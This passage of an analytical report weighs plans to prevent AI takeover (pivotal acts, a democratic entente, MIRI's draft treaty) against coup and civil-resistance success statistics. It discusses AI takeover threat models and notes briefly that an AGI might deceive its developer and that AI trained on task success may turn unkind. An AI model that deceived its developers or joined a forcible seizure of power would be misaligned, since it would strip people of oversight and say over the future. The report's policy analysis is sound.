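Amodei answers partly that China will build powerful AI whether or not the democracies hurry, so standing aside would only give it the lead. He also argues that a careful company in the lead can get others to improve, since recruits and customers reward good practice. But he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He wrote his recent essays partly to address this problem. Rules that bound every American company would answer Khlaaf and Myers West's objection better than one company's promise does. But such rules would do less to address competition from China, which may see slower American progress as a chance to catch up.

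Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, considers the entente "fundamentally flawed" whatever one thinks of its ethics. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he says it goes against American security interests and reports that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Amodei replies that he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Aschenbrenner is counting on the extra time a lead provides. Bauschard's question applies less to MAIM, which is supposed to stop every state before its AI gets that far, but MAIM depends on the saboteurs noticing in time.

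## The case against force and for prevention by agreement

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Andrew Critch accepts two of the main premises behind the pivotal act, that AGI could cause human extinction and that one safe AGI wouldn't remove the danger while other projects continue. Advocates say the danger arises if "the group" allows those projects to continue, but Critch would replace "the group" with "the world". If stopping the other projects is the world's job, a company doesn't have to plan on doing it alone. Critch thinks a company that does plan this causes harm long before it has an AI that could carry out the plan.

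### The cost of planning to use force

Critch's argument covers more than violence. A company might hack its competitors to destroy their data, wreck their hardware with tiny robots, run AI-written media campaigns to get them shut down by law, or threaten them. For any of these, it has to hire people who are willing to be at odds with the rest of the world. Critch expects other institutions to notice and stop cooperating with it.

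Trust inside the company suffers too. As the company grows, its members no longer know each other well, and some leave for rivals. A new employee who voices an opinion common outside the company starts to look like someone who might betray the plan. In a second post two months later, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch considers the chief executive's worry that an employee who would break into other companies for the greater good may have their own idea of what that is, and could walk out with the AGI on a thumb drive.

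If the company gets its powerful AI, its staff will have worked for years towards one moment, and competitors may soon shut them down or build defences. The staff will be under pressure to act at once, just when they most need to check whether their AI is safe.

Rivals also have reasons to behave worse if the winner plans to shut everyone else down. They would lose any say in the future and any chance to try their own ideas about safety. They may also fear for their lives, because an attack on their hardware could go wrong. Critch expects both the loss and the fear to make them more desperate and more willing to take risks. Keeping the plan secret wouldn't help for long, since people change jobs and talk.

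Critch gives no cases in which these predictions came true. The leading AI companies have raced without favouring pivotal acts, so fear of a forcible shutdown can't be the main cause of the race. That fear could still make the race worse, but nobody has measured by how much. His point about haste is more convincing, because it applies to any company that knows its lead is short.

### Who should hold the off switch

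Critch does want humanity to have a way to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He suggests non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that disable electronics and do less damage to everything else than bombs would. But he objects to AI companies planning to build such a weapon, much as someone might want an air force to be able to shoot down a hijacked airliner but not want airlines to own the missiles. An AI company would also probably use its AGI for the attack, and the AGI might be deceiving the company.

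Critch thinks advocates of pivotal acts wrongly assume that the developer must do everything itself, though one commenter thought the advocates just doubted that outsiders would help. Another commenter said that the less political ability a group has, the more powerful an AI it needs, and the harder that AI is to make safe. This commenter added that a shock like Covid can change officials' priorities without making them smarter, and people who have prepared can then get things done quickly.

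Critch's alternative is a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each do part of the work. In his example, the whole internet becomes much more secure and gains a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed the parts separately. Critch doesn't promise that a pivotal process will succeed, but he thinks it is safer, because the world doesn't change all at once, and easier, because nobody alarms others by trying to change everything alone.

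Yudkowsky pointed to the coercion hidden in this plan, and other commenters had technical doubts. The network would have to distinguish a rogue AI from a human hacker or an intelligence agency, and a clever AI could probably hack a system complicated enough to do that. One commenter thought that non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on explosives, so a false alarm might mean firing a missile, perhaps from the United States into China. Critch had asked readers to take the details for granted because his subject was how such a change comes about. But if each country is to control the emitters on its own territory, every country that matters has to join, and he doesn't say what the others should do if one refuses.

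### If people take over instead

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who co-wrote a report on AI-enabled coups, worries about what happens if a plan to seize power succeeds. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, he compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over by itself. He tentatively leans towards thinking the person would be worse.

Davidson finds today's AI systems kinder, more patient and more honest than people. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can watch it much more closely. But he is comparing the AIs and people that would actually seize power, not average ones. If an AI seizes power, an important part of its training has failed, which counts heavily against it. He expects people who would seize power to be more likely than others to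 have the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). Some people are also vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI.

Davidson's premise about kind AI looks weaker since the Hugging Face attack, though he foresaw part of the problem. He warned that developers would increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness.

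Some evidence supports his claim about personality. In *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020), Nai and Toros used ratings by more than 1,800 scholars to compare 14 politicians with autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin and Rodrigo Duterte, with 143 others who had run in recent elections. The autocrats scored lower on agreeableness and higher on all three dark traits. But the scholars knew what these politicians had done, so the ratings may partly reflect reputation. On average, only about six scholars rated each politician. Running for election is also very different from using an AI to seize the world.

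An advocate of a pivotal act could answer that the team would be nothing like Putin, because its members would be trying to save everyone. Davidson thinks that whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on how much they respect the law, property and other people's freedom. By that reasoning, a person with excellent goals but little respect for rules might seize power. He adds that a ruler who is already secure, in a world with plenty for everyone, has less reason to mistreat people than someone still fighting for power.

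A commenter in the forum discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* is much less hopeful about secure rulers, arguing that most conquerors in history had to treat at least some people well because they needed their cooperation, while a ruler with advanced AI might not need anybody. Another commenter still considers an AI takeover worse because it is much more likely to cause extinction, while things might improve later even under a terrible human ruler.

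If the people seizing power mean well, that answers part of Davidson's case but very little of Critch's. Rivals can't see intentions, so a well-meaning team would frighten them about as much as a cruel one. Well-meaning people may even hurry more if they believe that every month of delay endangers everyone. They can still be wrong about whether their AI is safe, and someone worse may steal or inherit their power.

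How bad a human takeover would be also affects whether a plan is worth its risks. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI takeover is 40 per cent if nobody acts, and that a plan would cut it to 10 per cent but add a 35 per cent chance of a human takeover. If the two are equally bad, the plan makes things worse, because the total risk rises from 40 to 45 per cent. If a human takeover is half as bad, the plan is worth it, because the total harm is then equivalent to a 27.5 per cent risk of an AI takeover.

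### Treaties and the force behind them

MIRI, whose co-founder made the case for the pivotal act, has produced a detailed plan that doesn't rely on one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries in halting the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

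The treaty would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Anyone who owns more than 16 top-end AI chips, or the equivalent (worth about $500,000 in 2025), would have to move them to monitored sites.

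The treaty also bans some research, because better algorithms have been reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After ten years at that rate, developers could reach the same level with less than a fifty-thousandth of the computation. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both impractical and wrong.

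A government that suspects another of cheating can first demand an explanation within five days and ask for an inspection. Sanctions and demands to hand over hardware may follow. As a last resort, a member may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the site. That member must explain publicly what it is doing, may not take territory or change the regime, and must stop once the danger is over. The other members promise not to retaliate.

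Members agree to all this in advance, which makes the treaty different from a pivotal act or from sabotage under MAIM. But the draft also allows attacks on countries that never joined. A member can leave with a year's notice, but it must give up its large chip clusters and could still face attack afterwards. Against a holdout, the treaty is a plan for prevention by force, although it has rules and the backing of many countries. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that states which understand the danger may attack dangerous AI projects even without a treaty, and that a treaty gives them alternatives to war.

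The treaty's rules are weakest between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. At first they are the only members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus. Either could veto an inspection of its own sites, and probably also a finding that its own air strike was unjustified. Scher and colleagues expect each country's intelligence services to keep checking independently, and either country could attack without the council's prior approval. The two superpowers would therefore still rely partly on mutual threats, as under MAIM, but the treaty would at least settle in advance much of what counts as a dangerous project.

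Similar measures have a mixed record of stopping countries from getting nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents for targeted force. They admit that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. The world has survived that failure, but they think a single superintelligence built outside an AI treaty would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

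Inside one country, police and courts can enforce a ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, includes prison sentences of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty". The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Abroad, it would rely on agreements and tools such as export controls. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a bill in Britain also seeks a ban.

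The British government is proposing a much milder agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would have four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should be used for things like science and medicine and kept away from bad actors. The announcement mentions no penalty for a country that ignores the compact, so enforcement would depend on public pressure and each country's own laws.

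### Will agreement come in time?

People who favour force reply that agreement will come too late, and the G20's recent record gives them some support. In September 2026 its members adopted *The AI Prosperity Compact*, which begins with AI's promise for industry and economic growth. All of them backed America's preference for existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). China and Russia were among them, but that same week a social media account linked to Chinese state television accused the US of using safety limits to assert control over AI, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The superpowers can evidently sign the same document on AI, at least when it requires little of them.

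Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their draft treaty did not exist, and that delay would make it harder to enforce. In the meantime, chips would spread and governments might build secret data centres. The treaty also assumes that nobody has yet trained an AI that can do much of the work of AI research. Once such a system exists, inspectors would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which is far more intrusive. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, governments may need these more intrusive controls now.

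MIRI answers that political will is often missing until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. In the meantime, it suggests smaller steps, including secure communication channels between American and Chinese officials. The hotline for AI incidents is a start on those channels. But the crisis that persuades governments might be the catastrophe an agreement was meant to prevent.

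Even a signed treaty might not hold, because a state that secretly built an obedient superintelligence could gain more than it would lose from any ordinary penalty. Manheim (2026) therefore proposes, in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, that states publicly agree to penalties larger than the gains from cheating. If the cheater became too strong to punish, its superintelligence could at least learn from the agreement what remedy people had wanted. This would help only if the superintelligence gave the agreement more weight than the state's orders.

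Force, like agreement, could come too late, since it requires aligned AI or an overwhelming lead and nobody yet has either. The risk of delay is a reason to prefer force only if one of these is likely to be ready before governments can agree.

### Where the sides disagree about the facts

Some of the dispute is about values, such as how much freedom people should give up for safety. Much of it, though, depends on questions of fact:

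- **How much time is there?** If rivals catch up within two years, as Yudkowsky expects, governments have to agree unusually fast.
- **Can inspectors find dangerous projects?** They have a good chance while training takes thousands of specialised chips, but not if better algorithms make a few ordinary computers enough.
- **Will governments act on evidence?** Wentworth doubts it, while MIRI takes hope from nuclear arms control.
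- **Does planning to use force make rivals more reckless?** Critch thinks so and Alexander doesn't.
- **Would force work, and for long enough?** A team or coalition has to stop every rival and then keep newcomers from starting again.
- **What would the winners do with their power?** Soares expects a competent team to give it up, and Davidson worries about the kind of person who would take it.
- **Is a human takeover better than an AI takeover?** If it is hardly better, a plan that makes one more likely has much less to offer.

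Past seizures of power can help us estimate how often people who try to take power succeed and how they treat everyone else afterwards, but not how many chips a dangerous AI will need or how soon someone will build it.

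## How often attempts to take power succeed

About half of all coup attempts succeed. Powell and Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded. *Coups and regimes* uses an October 2024 version of the same list, which has 491 attempts since 1950, and about half of those succeeded too.

Coups succeeded at similar rates in most of the world between 1950 and 2010: 46 per cent in the Middle East, 48 in the Americas, 52 in Africa and 56 in Asia. Europe's rate was lower, at 33 per cent, but it had only twelve attempts. Coups have become much rarer since they peaked in the mid-1960s, but their success rate has shown no lasting trend. It was high around 1970 and 1980, fell until about 2000, and then rose again, with 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeding.

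Researchers who build their own lists get similar results. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) covers 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) lists 477 military coups and compares this list with earlier ones.

| List | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
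| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Cline Center, military coups only | 1946–2005 | 511 | 227 | 44% |
| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |

The success rates differ partly because researchers disagree on how long plotters must hold power for an attempt to count as a success. Albrecht and colleagues require ten days, while Marshall and Marshall require a month. Marshall and Marshall also include more attempts than the others, so their longer requirement can't explain the whole gap.

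### Plots that never become attempts

These rates leave out coups that people planned but never attempted. In the Cline Center's totals, counting conspiracies as failures lowers the success rate from 54 to 41 per cent.

Even 41 per cent is probably too high for a group that has only a plan. If there were one secret, abandoned plot for every known conspiracy, the success rate would be about 33 per cent. Excluding conspiracies that governments invented would raise it, but nobody has a good count of those or of the secret plots.

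Counting conspiracies can also make small coups look less likely to succeed than they are. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, sorted the Cline Center's cases by breadth of support, treating all the coups in one country in one year as a single case. Of the 82 cases with broad popular support, 71 (87 per cent) succeeded. None of the 198 conspiratorial cases did. This is probably just a result of how the Cline Center defines a conspiracy, and it doesn't show that a small group that does act will lose.

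### Soldiers back the side they expect to win

Singh rejects two traditional explanations of why some coups succeed and others fail. One treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. The other treats it as a kind of election among people with guns, which the more popular side wins. Singh spent some 300 hours interviewing people who had taken part in coups, and his book examines in detail seven attempts in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union.

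*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with whom they backed. They were thinking of their own interests and of the soldiers they were responsible for, and they didn't want to be on the losing side. A coup is therefore what game theorists call a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that success depends on getting others to believe the coup will succeed.

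Suppose ten commanders each want to join a coup only if at least five of the others will. If they all expect the others to join, all ten do and the government falls, but if they all expect the others to stay loyal, nobody moves. Their weapons and opinions are the same in both cases. A hated ruler can therefore survive for years and then fall suddenly when commanders' expectations of each other change.

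In August 1991, senior Soviet officials and generals tried to seize power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. They had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance in Moscow. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters had little support and that their troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that soldiers would obey an order to attack the parliament, so they called off the attack and soon gave up.

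Baker and colleagues model this idea mathematically. Each person who might join a coup has a rough private impression of how strong the regime is. Joining brings a gain *b* if the coup succeeds and a loss *k* if it fails, while staying at home brings neither. If the chance of success is *p*, joining is worthwhile when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *k*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *k*/(*b* + *k*). Someone who would gain as much from success as they would lose from failure needs a better than even chance. If they would gain three times as much as they would lose, any chance above 25 per cent is enough.

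In the model, the regime's strength is the share of potential participants needed to bring it down. When everyone's impression of that strength is almost exactly right, and the loss from failing is set at 1, the regime falls if its strength is at most *b*/(1 + *b*). If *b* is also 1, that limit is one half. A regime with a strength of 60 per cent would then survive because people stay at home, each expecting the others to do the same, even though it would fall if they all rose together.

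Real people may not reason like this. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that gave the theory only limited support. In those experiments, simpler kinds of reasoning often explained people's choices better.

### Who leads the coup

Singh divides coups by the rank of their leaders. Generals usually lead coups from the top, majors and colonels lead those from the middle, and captains, sergeants and ordinary soldiers lead those from the bottom. He finds that the chance of success rises with rank. This suggests that firepower does not decide the outcome, because majors and colonels command the fighting units and would otherwise be expected to succeed most often.

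Albrecht and colleagues divide plotters slightly differently, separating "elite officers", who already belong to the political leadership, from "combat officers", who don't. By their count, elite officers succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts and combat officers in 29 per cent. The familiar figure of one half is therefore an average of two groups with very different chances of success.

An officer's rank doesn't always match his political position. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel when he led the Egyptian coup of 1952, which Albrecht and colleagues class as a combat officers' coup even though a general took part. Nasser was still a colonel when he pushed that general aside in 1954, but by then he belonged to the ruling junta, so they class the 1954 takeover as an elite coup.

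The gap fits Singh's theory, since people expect a coup attempt by the army's leaders to succeed. But it also fits other explanations. A defence minister knows more than a captain about how weak the government is, can reach the president more easily, and can wait for a good moment.

### Where Singh's theory is weaker

Singh argues that plotters need to control what people hear, and especially to convince everyone that the outcome is already decided. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over television stations and broadcast to the nation, but they still lost. President Erdoğan reached the public through a mobile phone, all the main opposition parties condemned the coup, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that one broadcast can't settle a coup in a country with many channels and social media, and that Singh was too quick to dismiss the role of civilians.

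Orbach also thinks Singh underrates ideology. In February 1936, junior officers in Japan killed several political leaders and occupied part of Tokyo, and for a while it looked as if much of the army might join them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Officers regarded him as divine, so even those who sympathised with the rebels could no longer support them. In Germany in July 1944, the plotters told other officers that the whole army was with them, but few believed it once they learned that Hitler was alive.

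Singh could reply that in both countries soldiers still joined the side they expected to win. That is true, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction, because it doesn't explain where those expectations come from. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* makes a similar point about popularity. Plotters may fail to persuade anyone because the government is well liked, and in that case the "election" theory partly explains the failure.

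The same review questions Singh's use of a failed coup in Ghana in 1967. Singh thinks the plotters came close because they had confused the senior officers. But the attempt ended when mid-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than a guess about who would win. If Singh can count both successes and failures as support, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against him.

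His choice of cases is another limitation. Seven of the eight he examined closely come from one country, and his statistics begin in 1950, which leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan. I trust the theory most for armies like Ghana's, where officers had seen many coups and knew that any side could lose.

### Plotters choose their moment

*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) offers a different explanation for why about half of coups succeed. Plotters choose when to act, and they wait until their chances justify the risk of execution. The success rate therefore reflects how much risk plotters will accept, and is only weak evidence of how strong the governments they attack are.

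If every group of plotters acted as soon as it had an even chance of winning, about half of all attempts would succeed, whether the government was weak or strong. Many groups would reach that point under a weak government, but hardly any would under a strong one. If governments everywhere became stronger, there would therefore be fewer coups but the success rate would stay the same, which is roughly what has happened since the 1960s.

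This also explains why the regional rates are so similar. It explains the gap between elite and combat officers less well, because it works only if the two groups accept very different odds. A minister with a comfortable life may refuse to act without a very good chance of success, while a captain who expects to die in a badly run war may accept a poor one. Capozza predicts that the people with the least firepower succeed most often, and the high success rate of elite officers seems to fit this, since most of them no longer lead fighting units themselves.

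Capozza and Singh both treat a coup as a coordination problem, but Singh mostly explains who wins after an attempt has started, while Capozza mostly explains when it starts. Capozza adds that the winners usually purge the losers, so an officer who might prefer to wait has a reason to strike first. A reputation for revenge can attract support, but only up to a point, because people are reluctant to help a junta that may turn on them next.

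Baker and colleagues assume that whether a coup begins depends only on how much the participants stand to gain, and that the regime's strength matters only afterwards. Capozza would reject this assumption, but it lets them separate the plotters' motive from the regime's strength. They conclude that coups have become less attractive over time, even after allowing for income, growth and the type of government. But if plotters consider the regime's strength before they move, Baker and colleagues may be attributing some of the effect of stronger governments to weaker motives.

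Researchers also disagree about whether crowds help a coup succeed. Capozza thinks success depends on weapons, command and closeness to the ruler, and that having more people doesn't help. The 87 per cent success rate of popular coups seems to contradict this. But crowds may join a coup because it is already winning, or the army may step in after protesters have nearly forced the ruler out.

One way to test Capozza's theory would be to compare countries by how they punish failed plotters. Plotters who expect exile should be willing to act on worse odds than those who expect execution, so they should fail more often. If failure rates were the same whatever the punishment, that would be evidence against the theory.

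### Africa since 2020

In allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell count 11 successful military takeovers and five failures in Africa from 2020 to December 2025. Burkina Faso and Mali had two successful coups each, and Chad, Gabon, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Madagascar, Niger and Sudan had one each. The fifth failure was in Benin, where the government regained control within about a day.

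Eleven of the 16 attempts succeeded, a rate of 69 per cent, but 16 attempts are too few to show that coups have become easier. If the real chance of success were still one half, luck alone would produce 11 or more successes about one time in ten.

The failed attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 brings the count to 11 successes and six failures, a success rate of 65 per cent, if no other case is added. According to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), soldiers fought forces loyal to the junta for several hours in the capital. Junior officers and frontline troops were reportedly involved. They were trying to remove General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who had commanded the presidential guard when he seized power in 2023. An insider's coup in Niger was therefore followed about three years later by a failed attempt by outsiders, as one would expect from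 Albrecht and colleagues' figures.

Ben Hammou and Powell think that plotters learn from successful coups abroad. They admit that studies comparing many countries have found little firm evidence of this, and Singh thinks the recent plotters draw more on their own countries' histories. But most statistical studies look for imitation within one to three years, which may be too short a period. Nasser's coup in Egypt in 1952 inspired officers across the region, yet the first successful imitation, in Iraq, came six years later. If plotters wait for signs that a coup will succeed, this supports Capozza's view that they choose favorable times to act.

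Public opinion is a less consistent guide to whether a coup succeeds. The army took power in Madagascar in October 2025 during a mass uprising. The year before, more than 60 per cent of people there had said that soldiers may remove leaders who abuse their power. The coup in Benin failed, even though support for army rule had tripled since 2013 to about a third of the population.

### Campaigns by people outside the state

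Most people who want to change a government don't command any troops. In Chenoweth and Stephan's data, nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time between 1900 and 2006, and armed campaigns 26 per cent. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for coups. A campaign counts as a success only if it achieves its whole stated aim, which is much harder than holding power for a week, but the data include only campaigns that became fairly large.

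Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often mainly because more people join them. People can join a protest or a strike without weapons or training, and without leaving their families to live in the hills. The average nonviolent campaign in their data had more than 200,000 participants, about four times as many as the average armed one. Large numbers make a country harder to run because tax collectors, factory workers and bank customers can all stop cooperating.

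The other part of the explanation is that soldiers and police change sides, as an army faction did when it turned on Marcos in 1986. They are less willing to shoot at a crowd that may include their relatives than at rebels who are shooting at them. Singh gives street protests little weight in coups, but his theory also helps explain why soldiers change sides, because a very large crowd shows all of them at the same moment that the ruler may be finished. A coup can be over before such a crowd forms, while a campaign can build one over months.

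Participation can't fully explain why movements succeed, since people also join movements that look likely to win. Chenoweth became known for observing that no campaign in the original data had failed once 3.5 per cent of the population was actively taking part. Chenoweth later identified exceptions, including the uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011, which failed despite very high participation.

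### Why campaigns now fail more often

In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that nonviolent campaigns had succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent since 2010. The success rate of armed campaigns had fallen even further, to about 8 per cent. Nonviolent campaigns had gone from being twice as likely to succeed as armed ones to about four times as likely, although both now usually failed.

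Chenoweth thinks nonviolent campaigns have changed. In the 1990s the average campaign involved about 2.7 per cent of the population at its peak, compared with only about 1.3 per cent since 2010. Movements that form quickly online can draw large crowds without having the organisation to keep up a strike. They also rely heavily on demonstrations, which a government can often wait out. Governments have also become better at dividing movements and at watching them through the networks that organisers use.

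These figures end in 2019, and some later cases will be hard to classify. Madagascar's 2025 uprising brought down the president, but an elite army unit removed him and a colonel took over. This could be counted as a successful protest campaign or as a successful coup.

### Do riots count as nonviolence?

Critics have challenged the 53 per cent figure on several grounds. Fabrice Lehoucq's *Does Nonviolence Work?* (2016) uses the history of Central America to question whether the data include enough failed attempts. Chenoweth and Stephan checked their data with experts, but this only partly answers the criticism, because experts can also forget the failures that the data miss.

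Other critics object to the word "nonviolent" because many campaigns given that label included riots, arson or fights with the police. Alexei Anisin, in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), revised the list of campaigns and put those with unarmed violence in a separate category. In the revised list, strictly peaceful campaigns no longer had a clear advantage over the rest.

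In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley examined 103 non-democratic countries from 1990 to 2004 and found that political liberalisation was more likely after riots. One of their examples is the Egyptian uprising of 2011. Crowds attacked police stations across the country, which wore out the police and made it harder for the government to keep control, while peaceful demonstrators held Tahrir Square.

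Chenoweth and Stephan can reply that they compared mostly unarmed crowds with organised armed groups, and that a crowd throwing stones is still very different from a guerrilla army. Kadivar and Ketchley's results do not suggest that the protesters would have done better with rifles. Riots may also be a sign of a large, angry movement that would have won anyway. In a separate 2015 study, Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found that an armed group fighting alongside a nonviolent campaign did not generally help it and tended to reduce participation.

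I find the critics persuasive about strict nonviolence but much less so about armed struggle. The 53 per cent success rate is for campaigns that were mainly unarmed, some of which were fairly violent. Even if better data lowered that rate by ten points, it would still be well above the 26 per cent for armed campaigns.

A harder problem is that people choose their methods in response to circumstances that also affect their chances of success. Rebels often take up arms after a government has crushed peaceful protest, so armed campaigns may face harsher opponents from the start. They also seek secession more often, and secession rarely succeeds by any method. Some of the gap between 53 and 26 per cent therefore reflects the harder task armed campaigns face. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for several features of the countries involved and still found an advantage for nonviolent campaigns, but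 no adjustment can include everything the rebels knew when they chose.

### What the rates mean for plans to prevent AI takeover

Coup success rates are a poor guide to the odds of a pivotal act, although they might encourage its advocates. Yudkowsky would accept much worse odds than 54 per cent, or even 41. But a coup succeeds when the people who already run a country decide to obey somebody else, and an AI company that disabled its rivals' chips would have no existing administration to take over abroad. It would also need to succeed everywhere. If it had to stop projects in five countries, with an independent 50 per cent chance in each, its chance of stopping all five would be about 3 per cent. The real figure could be much higher, because a technology that worked in one country would probably work in the others too, but we can't estimate it from the record of coups.

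Capozza's argument counts more heavily against the pivotal act. Officers who stay loyal usually keep their jobs and their lives, so they have good reason to wait until a coup has a decent chance of success. Someone who believes that everyone is about to die has almost nothing to lose by failing. In the formula *k*/(*b* + *k*), *k*, the loss from failing, is then close to zero, and so is the chance of success at which it makes sense to act. If people with that belief are the ones who act, we should expect them to fail much more often than coup plotters do. They could accept this and still think the attempt worthwhile, but they couldn't cite the 50 per cent figure in its favour.

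Elite officers have succeeded in 76 per cent of their coup attempts, which is the important figure for those who would rather trust a state. A national AI project would give very powerful tools to people in such positions, including senior officials and commanders. Amodei's safeguards against a government turning its weapons on its own citizens would have to work against these same people. The figure doesn't show whether China would give in to a coalition of democracies, because these officers were overthrowing their own governments.

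Singh's theory may apply to the coalition more directly than any of the rates do. A small country deciding whether to join the entente would want to know which side would win. If everyone believed in the coalition's lead, countries might join without a fight, but a few doubts could quickly make them hold back. Threats might help up to a point, as they do for Capozza's juntas, but members who feared the coalition would have a reason to distance themselves from it.

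People who prefer agreement to force can point out that armed campaigns have the worst record, so force isn't a reliable fallback for those who find politics too slow. But the 53 per cent success rate doesn't apply to their own plans, because a treaty between governments is not a mass uprising. Nor is a campaign for an AI pause, which asks a government to change a policy, and that is usually easier than removing the government. The fall in success rates since 2010 is still a warning that large demonstrations against AI development might change little unless officials, engineers or soldiers also refused to cooperate with it.

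All of this assumes that people with weapons can refuse orders, which may stop being true if machines replace soldiers.

Better data could settle some of these questions. Historians could use police and intelligence archives to follow plots from the first meeting, including those that came to nothing, and so count secret plots instead of guessing their number. Researchers could check whether the plotters in successful coups still had what they wanted ten years later. The most useful list for this report would cover attempts by one state to stop another's weapons programme by sabotage, bombing or threats. The list would be short, and people would dispute many of the entries, since a programme that stops after an attack might have stopped anyway.

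## What kind of government follows

Nate Soares hopes that a team able to stop every other AI project would then let the rest of humanity decide what comes next. If coup leaders usually keep promises to let others decide, a well-meant seizure of power is much less frightening.

### Elections after coups

In Greece in 1967 and in Mali in 1991, soldiers overthrew deeply unpopular governments after street protests. Mali's officers held competitive elections and gave up power. The Greek colonels stayed until 1974, when their botched intervention in Cyprus brought Greece close to war with Turkey.

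The dates may explain much of the difference. Marinov and Goemans (2013), in *Coups and Democracy*, found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, while most later ones led to competitive elections. An earlier version of the paper, *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011), covered 210 successful coups between 1960 and 2004. Competitive elections followed within five years of 25 per cent of the 167 coups up to 1990, and of 74 per cent of the 43 later ones.

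An election counts as competitive if the opposition may take part, more than one party may run and the leader's office is at stake. It doesn't have to be fair, so Goemans and Marinov also checked who won. Foreign observers judged 82 per cent of the later elections they monitored to be free and fair. In both periods, the coup leader was out of power after about three-quarters of the elections. If that share also holds for elections within five years of a coup, a little over half of the coups after 1990 were followed within that time by an election that left the coup leader out of power, compared with about a fifth of the earlier ones.

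Goemans and Marinov explain the change with a model in which a plotter decides whether to attempt a coup and, if it succeeds, whether to hold an election or try to rule without one. Ruling without an election is worth 1 to the plotter, and losing everything is worth 0. An election produces the policies that the typical voter wants, which are worth *t* to the plotter. An attempt to rule without an election succeeds with probability *β*, so an election is better for the plotter when *t* is greater than *β*.

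A successful coup is therefore worth the larger of *t* and *β*. The plotter multiplies that value by *α*, the probability that the coup succeeds, and compares the result with *s*, the value of leaving the current government alone.

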